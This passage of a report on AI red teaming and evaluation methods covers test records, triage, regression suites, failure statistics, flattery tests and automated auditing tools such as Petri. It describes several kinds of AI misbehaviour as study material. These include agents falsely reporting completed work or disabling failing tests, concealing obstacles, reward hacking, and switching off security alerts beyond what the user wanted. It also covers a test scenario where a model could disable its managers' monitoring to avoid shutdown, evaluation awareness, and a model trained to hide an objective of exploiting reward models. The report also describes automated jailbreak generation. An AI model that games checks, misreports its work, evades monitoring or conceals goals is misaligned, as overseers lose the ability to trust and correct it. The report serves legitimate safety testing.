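"The model gave bad medical advice" is too vague a finding for anyone to know what to fix. Ahmad and colleagues describe some common parts of a better record: the conversation, its category, a risk rating (perhaps low, medium or high), and notes explaining the rating and anything else a reader needs to know. Staff also need to know whether the behaviour recurs, which isn't on that list, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

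Suppose a tester gives a model a hospital discharge letter and asks for a simple summary. The letter tells the patient to take one tablet twice a day, but the summary says two tablets twice a day. A usable record of this invented case might look like this:

| Part of the record | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| Conversation | The full letter, the request and the summary, with the model version, settings and date |
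| Category | Medicine; misreading a document |
| Severity | High, because a patient who followed the summary would take double the dose |
| Reasoning | The letter also mentions an old prescription for two tablets. The model may have confused the two, and the summary sounds certain, so a patient has no reason to check it |
| Recurrence | The error appeared in 3 of 20 attempts with this letter, and in none of 20 after the tester removed the old prescription |

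The reasoning gives engineers something to investigate. Without it, they might add a warning about medicines when the real problem is that the model confuses old and current information, which could also affect contracts and tax forms. Three errors in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so someone should repeat the test before concluding how common the error is or whether the old prescription caused it.

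Some of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed were unsure whether to count a prompt as a successful attack if it worked once and then failed, or if it worked on one model but not another. Interviewees also had trouble with replies in which a model first refused and then gave harmful help anyway. A record that contains only "pass" or "fail" leaves out these details.

Details of a conversation, such as its language, can matter more than the tester expects. One interviewee described asking a model in English and in Chinese whether long use of a mobile phone affects eyesight. The English reply harshly predicted that it would ruin the user's vision, while the Chinese reply dismissed the concern and encouraged the user to carry on. If the tester had recorded only a translation of the question, nobody could have reproduced the difference.

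Agents take actions that the conversation alone doesn't record. Ahmad and colleagues expected records to become more complicated as models began using tools, and OpenAI now recommends that evaluators review samples of the model's work in every assessment. An agent may say it completed a task when its action record shows it didn't, so a tester who saved only the final message would have no evidence of the failure.

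### Triage: deciding what a finding means

After a campaign, staff check whether the developer's existing policies cover each finding. The discharge letter is a simple case because no reasonable policy allows a summary to double the dose, so staff can send the finding straight to the people who improve the model.

Other findings raise doubts about the policy itself. A rule against guessing anything about a person from their voice would prevent some offensive guesses, but it would also stop the model from telling a language learner what accent they seem to have. OpenAI decided that GPT-4o should refuse to judge a speaker's intelligence, because a voice can't reveal it, but could give a cautious answer about an accent. The model followed these rules in 60% of test cases at an early stage and 84% at release.

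Where no policy applies, staff may find it hard to write one because people disagree about what counts as harm. Two of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees struggled to say whether a model that supplied the lyrics of a popular song had violated copyright. One of the two also removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. Another interviewee, working abroad, was unsure how to classify prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from that of his home country. The tester's written reasoning helps staff see that such a dispute is about the rule, and that retraining the model won't settle it.

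Staff then have to decide which problems to fix first and check that the fixes work. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recommend tracking every issue, ranking issues by risk, and making sure that fixes don't cause new problems. They argue that red teaming without these steps is only a performance. Ahmad and colleagues describe how findings have led to changes at OpenAI, but not what share of findings did. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often staff reviewed a serious finding and decided not to change the model.

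### Turning findings into repeatable tests

Staff can keep a tester's discovery useful by turning it into an evaluation that they run again on later versions of the model.

OpenAI did this with DALL·E 3. Red teamers had found gaps in its protection against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. For some of these subjects, staff had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red teamers' own. In the finished product, a language model receives the user's request first and passes a description to the image generator. GPT-4 also judged whether this language model refused each forbidden request or rewrote it enough to make it acceptable. Using GPT-4 for both steps made a large test practical, but a model that both writes the prompts and judges the responses may miss the same problems twice, so people still need to read a sample.

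A good evaluation should also reveal when a fix has gone too far. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices but still recognise a famous quotation, whoever was speaking, so it tested both. Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers about quotations rose from 70% to 83%. If OpenAI had measured only the refusals, it would not have known that the final model still failed about one in six legitimate requests.

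OpenAI also used text-to-speech software to convert existing written tests into speech, which was much quicker than recording new questions. But the artificial speech left out parts of real conversation, such as background noise and people talking over each other, and the software itself might cause a wrong answer. These tests therefore could not fully replace the people who talked to the model.

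Evaluations become less informative as models improve. By 2026, GPT models were doing so well on some of OpenAI's older safety tests that the results no longer distinguished one model from the next. OpenAI replaced some of these tests with ones based on difficult conversations from real use, especially conversations that its existing models had handled badly. OpenAI reports that it assessed Astra on requests from real use and from human red teamers. Because these cases are deliberately hard, Astra's failure rate on them does not show how often it fails ordinary users.

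Rerunning old attacks on a new model, as OpenAI did with Astra, is a form of regression testing. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. High scores on known attacks can be misleading, though, because developers may use the same findings to train the model, which may then do worse on new attacks. To reduce this problem, OpenAI took half the prompts in Astra's fixed attack tests from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training material.

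Smaller companies may find it harder to keep their tests up to date. Lee and Kahng (2026) argue in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* that red teaming is often a separate event whose results rarely enter a lasting set of tests. They built a tool for people who develop applications on top of existing models. When a developer marks a reply as wrong and gives a short reason, the tool suggests similar cases to label. It saves all of these cases, so the developer can check whether new instructions to the model fix the fault without breaking something else. In a study with 16 people, participants built larger test sets and wrote more detailed instructions with the tool than with a simpler version. This is encouraging, but the study was small and did not involve frontier developers, whose models take far longer to change than an application's instructions.

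### The GPT-4o voice example

OpenAI already knew that a model able to produce speech could help someone impersonate another person. But GPT-4o also occasionally imitated its users' voices without being asked. This fault is easy to miss in a written transcript because the words themselves may be acceptable.

Rules against fraud and impersonation did not quite fit, since the user had done nothing wrong. OpenAI also considered what users would want, and concluded that the assistant should keep using the voice set for it. This made the problem easier to test, because checking whether the model is still using one of a few approved voices is much simpler than deciding how similar two voices must be before one counts as an imitation of the other.

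OpenAI responded by using recordings in the approved voices as examples of ideal replies during post-training. Because this did not remove the fault completely, it also added a classifier that checks the audio while the model is speaking and blocks the output if the voice no longer matches the selected one.

OpenAI tested the classifier on human voices, other approved voices, and clips in which the model had copied a voice from its input. The classifier caught every meaningful departure from the selected voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 4 or 5 of every 100 alarms were false. OpenAI acknowledged that it might cut off more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English.

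OpenAI reports a perfect detection rate but no sample size, so readers can't tell how often the test might miss a departure. If OpenAI had tested 300 departures and caught them all, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. The test is still useful because OpenAI can repeat it whenever it changes the model or its voices, without waiting for another tester to hear the problem by chance.

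### Testing the model or testing the product

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming focuses too much on models and neglects the products, organisations and people around them. They want testing to begin when someone first proposes a system, with questions such as whether AI is needed at all. Testing would continue through design, data collection, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired. Red teamers would examine what the model says and also, for example, how people might rely on the system too much.

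The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues partly support this criticism. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked on single messages and replies, although some harm develops only over a long conversation. They also tended to assess risk for people in general, without asking how a reply might affect a child or an older person. But most were academics, who often have access only to a model and not to the product a company is building around it.

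Developers at least sometimes test the finished product as well as the bare model. GPT-4o's last group of testers used the phone app. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked for security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which could carry out tasks for users, although OpenAI called this a preliminary step. OpenAI also tested how Astra behaved in realistic browsing and office environments, including whether it made purchases without permission or deleted data.

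The complaint about timing is harder to answer, because even a test of the finished app comes after the company has decided to build it. Majumdar and colleagues offer an argument and a framework, but they don't compare projects that followed the framework with projects that didn't. Testers also still need to test the model on its own, because the safeguards around it can hide its weaknesses.

A developer also can't reproduce every place where people will use its model. For example, OpenAI could discover before release that a model sometimes doubles the dose when summarizing a discharge letter, but only the hospital can find out whether its nurses check the summary against the original before giving it to the patient.

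## Which practices find reliability failures?

Careful records only help if a failure occurs during testing and somebody recognises it. A model may invent a court case within an hour of testing, but it can take a lawyer to notice. Anyone would notice an agent deleting the wrong folder, but this might happen only once in 10,000 tasks. Testers therefore need several practices, because each is good at finding only some kinds of failure.

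| Failure | Practice most likely to find it |
|---|---|
| Invented facts | Expert grading against a rubric |
| Overconfidence | Expert grading, and comparing the model's stated confidence with its results |
| Flattery | Pairs of questions that differ only in what the user seems to want, and spot checks |
| Ignored instructions | Automatic checks for simple rules, and staff use for rules the model misreads |
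| False reports of completed work | Comparing the agent's final message with the record of its actions |
| Decline over long conversations | Simulated conversations, with the same question in a fresh conversation for comparison |
| Regressions from the previous version | Regression suites, then trials with a small share of users |

### How many tries a tester needs

If a failure occurs with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, 3,000 test conversations give only about a 26% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000. In a product with a million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times daily.

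Testers can find rare failures with far fewer tests if they have a good idea of where to look. Suppose a model misstates the deadline in one of every 10,000 contract summaries, but in one of every 100 when an amendment has changed the deadline. A tester who uses only contracts with amended deadlines needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the error.

Those 300 summaries would show that the fault exists, but not how often users will encounter it. To estimate that, the tester also needs to know how common amended contracts are. If 1% of contracts are amended, and the model makes the mistake in 1% of those and never in the others, the overall rate is one in 10,000.

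The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request about one contract are much less informative than requests about 300 different contracts, because the model may handle that contract well every time.

### Invented facts and overconfidence

Expert grading is the most dependable way to find errors that sound right. The experts first write a rubric, which lists what a good answer to each question must and must not contain. For a question about the maximum dose of paracetamol, a doctor might require the correct limit and a warning for people with liver disease, and take off marks for an invented source. Two experts then grade a sample of answers separately, without knowing which model wrote them. They compare grades, discuss disagreements and rewrite any unclear criteria before grading the rest.

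A rubric should also reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead earns minus one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

The experts' agreement needs checking too, and the obvious measure of it is misleading. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers as follows:

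| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 85 | 5 |
| First grader fails | 5 | 5 |

Two graders who each pass 90% of answers would often agree even if they graded at random. They would both pass an answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieve. If they agree on 90 answers out of 100, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each grader had passed half the answers and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80.

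In the table, the second grader failed only five of the ten answers that the first grader failed. A developer who relied on either grader alone could miss many of the failures that the other would find.

Published figures on how often automated graders agree with people often don't report passes and failures separately. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of how models handle everyday dangers in conversations that include images, used Claude Opus 5.5 as its grader. People checked 300 of the conversations and agreed with the grader on safety in 269 (89.7%), on helpfulness in 264 (88%), and on both in 261 (87%). These results are encouraging, but readers would need that breakdown to know how well the grader found unsafe replies.

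For factual errors, a developer may want to know both how many claims are wrong and how many answers contain a serious mistake. Aigazine, a news site, gives the following figures from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December 2025 with GPT-5.2:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
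| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

OpenAI tested the models on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access graded the answers. About one answer in 17 from GPT-5.2 had a major error, even though the error rate per claim was tiny, because an answer can contain many claims. GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so a newer version isn't always more accurate. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, and these rates may not apply to the GPT-6 family. OpenAI's October 2026 update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has sections on hallucinations and on performance in cases that users had flagged. Flagged cases are a good source of hard questions, but users can only flag the errors they notice.

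Overconfidence requires a different measurement, because a model can be right most of the time and still give probabilities that are much too high. Testers can ask it for the probability that each answer is correct, then group the answers by probability. If only 70 of the 100 answers it rated 90% certain are correct, the model is overconfident.

Research questions may have no answer key, so experts have to judge the answers. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

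The graders were less impressed, and so far had given no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". Anthropic would have missed this if it had only asked the participants whether the model was useful.

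### Flattery

To find out which of two versions people prefer, staff usually run a blind side-by-side comparison. They collect prompts that resemble real use and run each one through both versions with the same settings. Software removes the models' names and randomises which answer appears on the left, because some graders favour whichever answer they read first. A grader picks the better answer or declares a tie, and writes a short reason. Staff then count the wins overall and for each kind of prompt, and read the reasons.

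A small lead in these comparisons is weak evidence that one version is better. Suppose the new version wins 520 of 1,000 comparisons, with no ties. The standard error of the win rate is about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55%. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this far from an even split would occur about one time in five. The team would need about 2,400 comparisons for the interval around a 52% win rate to exclude 50%, and about 4,900 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 52%. Even 4,900 may be too few if the comparisons reuse a small number of prompts, because graders judging the same two answers tend to agree.

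Side-by-side comparison is good at finding clumsy writing and answers that miss the point, but it is bad at finding flattery because people often prefer the answer that praises them. If a developer also trains the model on graders' preferences, the model can become more flattering while its win rate improves.

Testers can look for flattery more directly by changing only what the user seems to want to hear. For example, they could have the model rate the same business plan in two separate conversations, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's. Suppose they test 200 plans, and the model rates 30 higher when they are presented as the user's, 8 lower, and the rest the same. Random variation should move the ratings in both directions about equally often. It would produce a split as uneven as 30 to 8 less than once in a thousand such tests, so this result is strong evidence of flattery.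 Counting only the 30 would overstate the problem, because some of those differences are also random.

Another test is to object to a correct answer without giving a reason. A model that tends to agree with users will often abandon the answer. The tester should also object to some wrong answers, since otherwise a model that never changes its answers would get a perfect score.

In August 2025, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 showed substantially less sycophancy, researchers' usual word for flattery. Such claims are easier to assess if the developer publishes the pairs of prompts and counts how often the model's answers change in each direction.

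Spot checks can find kinds of flattery that nobody has written a test for. An experienced tester uses the model without a script, often asking questions from their own work whose answers they know. They push back, rephrase questions, and write down anything that seems off. Someone else then tries to reproduce the problem, and if it recurs, staff can write a test for it. No test for flattery informed OpenAI's decision in 2025 to release an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

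Spot checks are better at finding common faults than rare ones. One person who has 50 conversations has about a 39% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100. Ten people who each have 50 conversations together have over a 99% chance, provided they use the model in different ways. Expectations can also influence testers, so it helps to give them the old and new versions without saying which is which.

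### Ignored instructions

A program can check whether thousands of responses follow simple instructions, such as a 100-word limit or a ban on bullet points. Conflicting instructions are harder to test. For example, a company that runs a tutoring app may tell the model not to give away answers, and a student may then insist on having one. Developers test which instruction takes priority, and they call this ordering the instruction hierarchy.

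In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's models. OpenAI included tests of the instruction hierarchy and hallucination. An exchange like this is a useful check on a developer's own tests, which may suit its own models too well. But these models were already public, so any faults had reached users.

Fixed tests also cover restrictions on agents. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Sol and Luna obeyed them and respected warnings. Such tests can find an agent that ignores a clear prohibition, but they are less likely to find one that follows an instruction in a way nobody intended, like the OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts because its user didn't want Slack messages.

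Some reliability failures tend to appear when staff use an unreleased model for their own work. The developer puts the new version into the tools employees already use and asks them to work as normal. Employees report anything strange, ideally with a button that saves the whole conversation and the agent's actions. Monitoring software flags other cases. Researchers then look for patterns across the cases and try to reproduce the failures.

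Staff can give a model far more tasks than a small group of testers can. If 2,000 employees each give it three tasks a day, they reach 30,000 tasks in a working week, enough for a 95% chance that a 1-in-10,000 failure occurs at least once. If staff and monitors together notice only one such failure in five, the company needs about 150,000 tasks, or five weeks, for a 95% chance of noticing one.

Internal use has other limits. OpenAI acknowledges that its own workloads reflect how its researchers work, so the findings may not apply elsewhere. For example, a company with many programmers is likely to find coding faults quickly but could easily miss a model that confuses people about their pensions. Safeguards that block an action also keep staff from seeing what the model would have done next, and changes in users and tasks make it hard to compare one model with another.

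### False reports of completed work

Testers find false reports by comparing an agent's final message with the record of its actions. For example, an agent that has repaired a program may report that every test passes when the record shows that it disabled two tests that had failed.

Test designers can create these situations by including an obstacle, such as a missing file or a tool that doesn't work. Because they know what the obstacle is, they can check whether the model mentions it. OpenAI calls concealing or misrepresenting an obstacle "blocker deception". Its October 2026 update covers blocker deception and a test with a broken search tool. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which OpenAI published on 17 November 2026, also covers blocker deception.

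A developer should report these tests separately. The GPT-6.2 models had a greater tendency to omit obstacles, but on most alignment evaluations they performed much like GPT-6 Astra, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes. An average over all the evaluations could therefore have hidden a change that many users would care about more than the other results.

Gray Swan, the testing company, measures a closely related fault called reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives these rates from 25 scenarios:

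| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to dismiss. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is much less certain, because a model that cheated every time in just one of the 25 scenarios would score 4%. The figures can include shortcuts that a model openly told the user about, so they are not rates of false reporting. Gray Swan pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, although OpenAI has also hired it to test Astra.

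### Decline over long conversations

The weaknesses of short tests are a main subject of Anthropic's guidance on safety evaluations, published on 13 November 2026. The guidance gives recommendations based on the company's experience and does not report an experiment. Anthropic wants a safety evaluation to measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its abilities, so the evaluation should consider whether a reply makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be.

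A single prompt can misrepresent this tendency because people often ask for something harmful in stages. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but together they can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people.

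Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The conversation can then develop differently on each run, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. Graders assess the whole conversation, and the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

Refusal rates can be badly misleading if testers report only refusals of harmful requests. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same subjects. One model refuses all 200. Another refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 3 of the harmless ones. On harmful requests alone, the first model scores higher, 100% to 95%, even though it is useless. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives outside researchers the same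 advice and asks them to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail.

If a model reliably refuses to help with explosives but readily helps with fraud, its average refusal score doesn't describe its behaviour on either subject. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether a general tendency to refuse harmful requests exists, and whether it alone explains the responses to HarmBench, a well-known benchmark.

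*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner), shows how testers can study conversation length systematically. One model plays a user with a given personality and applies pressure on a particular safety topic. The tested model plays the companion without being told directly what the test is about. It receives only its character description, the conversation and a fixed prompt to reply. Another model labels each conversation safe or unsafe and identifies the replies that made it unsafe. The researchers generated 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns), or 5,200 in all.

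A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so a higher failure rate per conversation does not show that the model gets worse as the conversation goes on. If a model has a constant 2% chance of failing at each turn, it will fail at least once in about 13% of seven-turn conversations (1 − 0.98^7). Researchers can use the labels showing which replies were unsafe to check whether failures become more common at later turns.

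A tester can look for ordinary decline, such as forgetting an instruction, by asking the same question at the end of a long conversation and at the beginning of a new one. Suppose the user asks for metric units at the start of both conversations. If the model uses miles in 4% of the short conversations and 12% of the long ones, 200 of each would normally be enough to distinguish a real decline from chance. Anthropic recommends causal tests like this one, in which the tester changes only one thing and sees whether the behaviour changes.

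Failing a whole conversation for one bad reply makes sense when that reply could help a criminal, but it is too blunt for many reliability failures. A model that gives a wrong date in its second reply and corrects it in the third is much less of a problem than one that repeats the error for an hour, so testers should record corrections as well as errors.

Ryan lists Anthropic's three priorities for developers: deciding what to measure before testing, checking automated graders against human judgment, and reporting statistical uncertainty. All three apply equally to reliability. Simulated users are weak at imitating real people, who change the subject, misremember what they said earlier and return the next day, so testers should compare simulated conversations with real ones.

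### Regressions from the previous version

Anthropic warns that without good tests, a team may discover faults only after release and then create new ones with each fix. A regression suite reduces this risk by testing the old and new versions on the same tasks. Staff choose the tasks from past failures and from things the old version did well, use the same settings for both versions, and examine every task where the result changed.

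A test suite should cover more than the behaviour a developer wants to improve. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to improve its responses to people in distress, and also tested the old and new versions on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%.

These rates are high because SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, and they do not describe everyday use. The two scores alone also don't show whether the update made the model less accurate. On a 1,000-question test, a two-point fall could come from 100 new errors and 80 corrections, which could easily be chance, or from 21 new errors and one correction, which would be strong evidence of a regression. Developers should therefore publish the number of changes in each direction along with the two scores.

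Large test suites produce false alarms. If staff run 200 tests and use the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, they should expect about ten apparent changes even when the two model versions are identical. They can rerun those ten tests with new samples before looking for a cause.

Test settings have to match the settings people use, as well as each other. In its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, because these account for the vast majority of use. It ran capability tests at the highest setting to find the limit of what the models could do. Most people who want a quick answer will never use the highest setting, so the lower settings are usually more informative about reliability.

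Regression suites lead developers to change models. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it found that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. But passing a suite is less convincing if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes. nostalgebraist, a writer on the Alignment Forum, made this objection to Anthropic's testing of Claude 4. If staff run the same tests on many checkpoints, use the results to guide training, and release a version once enough tests pass, that version will pass almost by definition. Tests written after training, like some of OpenAI's for Astra, partly avoid this problem.

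OpenAI also tests models on real conversations. It takes a fixed set of past conversations, removes details that identify the users, and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, a separate language model simulates the tools' replies, using a copy of the original files and the recorded actions. This comparison is fairer than one between models doing different work. The simulated tools can still make mistakes that show the model it is being tested, and OpenAI expects newer models to be better at noticing them.

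Evaluation awareness is a growing problem at Anthropic too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. A score of 6 means that evidence from inside the model connects its awareness of the test to a specific choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Until developers can measure the effect, a good result on a regression suite needs support from real use.

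Developers can compare a new version with the old one by first giving it to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, chosen at random. Staff compare the two groups' complaints, ratings and how often people ask for another answer. If nothing seems wrong, they increase the share in stages, and if something does, they return everyone to the old version. The comparison is fair only if users are assigned at random. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first, so their experience could reveal faults but could not support a fair comparison with ordinary users of the previous model.

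These trials can detect changes that are much too small for a team of testers to notice. If complaints rise from 2.0% to 2.2% of conversations, the developer needs about 80,000 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A popular product can reach that number quickly, though the developer needs more conversations if the same people contribute many each. Trials also test the whole service, including the servers, so they can catch problems like the infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025.

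However, users can't complain about a fault they don't notice. They may give an agent a high rating because they believe its false claim that it finished the work, or because they enjoy its flattery. Staff therefore need experts to read a sample of conversations from both groups, with the users' permission. Staff should also decide in advance how long the trial will run and what result would stop it. If they check every day and act on the first difference that crosses the 5% threshold, they will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time.

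## What do people add now that models can test models?

Experts can read only a small part of what a model writes, so developers increasingly use other models as testers. In a typical automated test, a person describes a situation to examine. One model plays the user in that situation, and sometimes simulates the user's software, while the model under test responds. A third model, the automated grader, scores the conversation against written criteria. People then read some of the transcripts, usually starting with those that scored worst.

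People who read only the conversations with the worst scores won't see the failures that the grader missed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a serious fault, and the grader flags 200 conversations, 80 of them faulty. The other 20 faulty conversations are among the 9,800 that passed, and a person who reads 100 of those at random has only about an 18% chance of seeing one. Random checks can expose a grader that misses many faults, but they are unlikely to find the rare cases that a fairly good grader misses.

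### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that automates most of this process. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" that describes a scenario as if briefing a colleague. In one scenario, a model called the auditor plays a hospital administrator who asks an AI system to review a complicated case. The patient's files include a memo about managers' plans to shut down any system that favours expensive treatments. The AI system could use a settings file to turn off the managers' monitoring. The auditor makes up the files and the tools' responses as it goes, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

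A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as whether the tested model deceived the user. The judge has to quote the relevant passages before summarising them, because Anthropic found that this made it less likely to invent details.

When Anthropic released Petri, it tested 14 models on 111 seed instructions, using five models in turn as auditor and judge. This produced 555 conversations per tested model. If a typical transcript were 15,000 words, which takes about an hour to read, one person would need about 14 working weeks to read one model's conversations.

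Anthropic's researchers read some of the transcripts anyway and found that in some scenarios, models had tried to report their simulated employers for wrongdoing, which the scores would not have shown. The researchers then varied four possible influences on this behaviour. Models reported less often when the company was doing nothing wrong, but some still tried to report a company for dumping clean water in the ocean. These models seem to have been responding partly to the kind of story they were given.

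Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic later handed the tool's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that people would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in scenarios.

### OpenAI's combination of people and automation

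OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes using people, automated attackers and mixtures of the two. Automated attackers can produce far more examples than people, but OpenAI found that they often repeated known strategies, or came up with new ones that didn't work.

OpenAI's researchers tried to get more varied attacks by using one model to choose the goals and another to carry out the attacks. The first model listed kinds of forbidden advice that a red teamer might try to obtain, such as how to steal a car. The researchers then trained the second model to get that advice from ChatGPT. They rewarded it for achieving the specific goal and for using attacks that differed from its earlier ones. Without the reward for variety, a model that found one successful trick could keep using it.

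People still had to decide which areas to test and what counted as forbidden advice. OpenAI still used both people and automation to test GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

### Success rates, speed and variety

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a website where people practise breaking the security of AI systems. Their employer, Dreadnode, runs the site. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles. Many of the puzzles involved getting a language model to reveal hidden text. Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send requests.

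The researchers used simple rules, a statistical classifier and two language models to identify automated sessions. They then counted how often a user eventually solved a puzzle:

| Approach | Cases (one user, one puzzle) | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |
| Both manual and automated | 187 | 63.1% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |

Automation may not have caused all of this large gap. Users who can write an attack program may be more skilled to begin with, and they also made far more attempts, averaging about 470 per automated session compared with eight per manual one. The researchers' initial rules also classified any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who gave up quickly lowered the manual success rate.

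When manual users did succeed, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automation. But Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. They suggest that people are better at creative leaps and programs at systematic search. Their timings only partly support this, since manual users were 6.7 times faster on one of the puzzles the paper classifies as systematic search.

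Crucible users also find out immediately whether an attack worked. A tester looking for bad medical advice doesn't get this immediate feedback, so these results are most relevant to weaknesses that a program can check for.

Automated red teaming can also have a high success rate with prompts that vary little. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, tried to add some of the variety that comes from human testers' different backgrounds. Their software rewrites test prompts from the point of view of an invented person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. They compared eight versions of it with an existing automated method on six models, starting from up to 150 HarmBench prompts.

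Personas could raise the success rate without making the prompts less varied, but the size of the increase depended on the persona and how the software used it. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, judged the replies and was one of the six models tested, so its blind spots may have affected the results.

Deng and colleagues also watched 11 industry practitioners use a version of the software that let them write their own personas and edit its suggestions. The suggestions led participants to try ideas they would not have thought of, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. When participants had written the persona in the first person, they were more reluctant to make a request more harmful. The study is small, but it is evidence that automation can broaden a person's testing as well as replace some of it.

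### The model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment to test whether people could discover an objective that a model had learned to conceal. Researchers trained the model to exploit mistakes in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model. They trained it on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. In one example, the model explains photosynthesis, needlessly restates a percentage as odds, and ends by recommending documentaries. An attentive person would probably notice something odd but would still have to work out why the model did it.

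Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the results of the original experiment. The four teams' methods included testing the model's behaviour, examining its internal workings and analysing its training data. Several teams found the model's objective and the specific biases it was exploiting. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. With only four teams, it is hard to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

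*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent with tools for conversation, data analysis and examining the model's internals found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, but running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to the agents' success, so the human teams' dependence on data was probably not just a matter of skill.

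The human teams did better than the single agents, but one agent is not equivalent to a team of researchers. The agents' scores may be too high, because Anthropic used this task while developing them.

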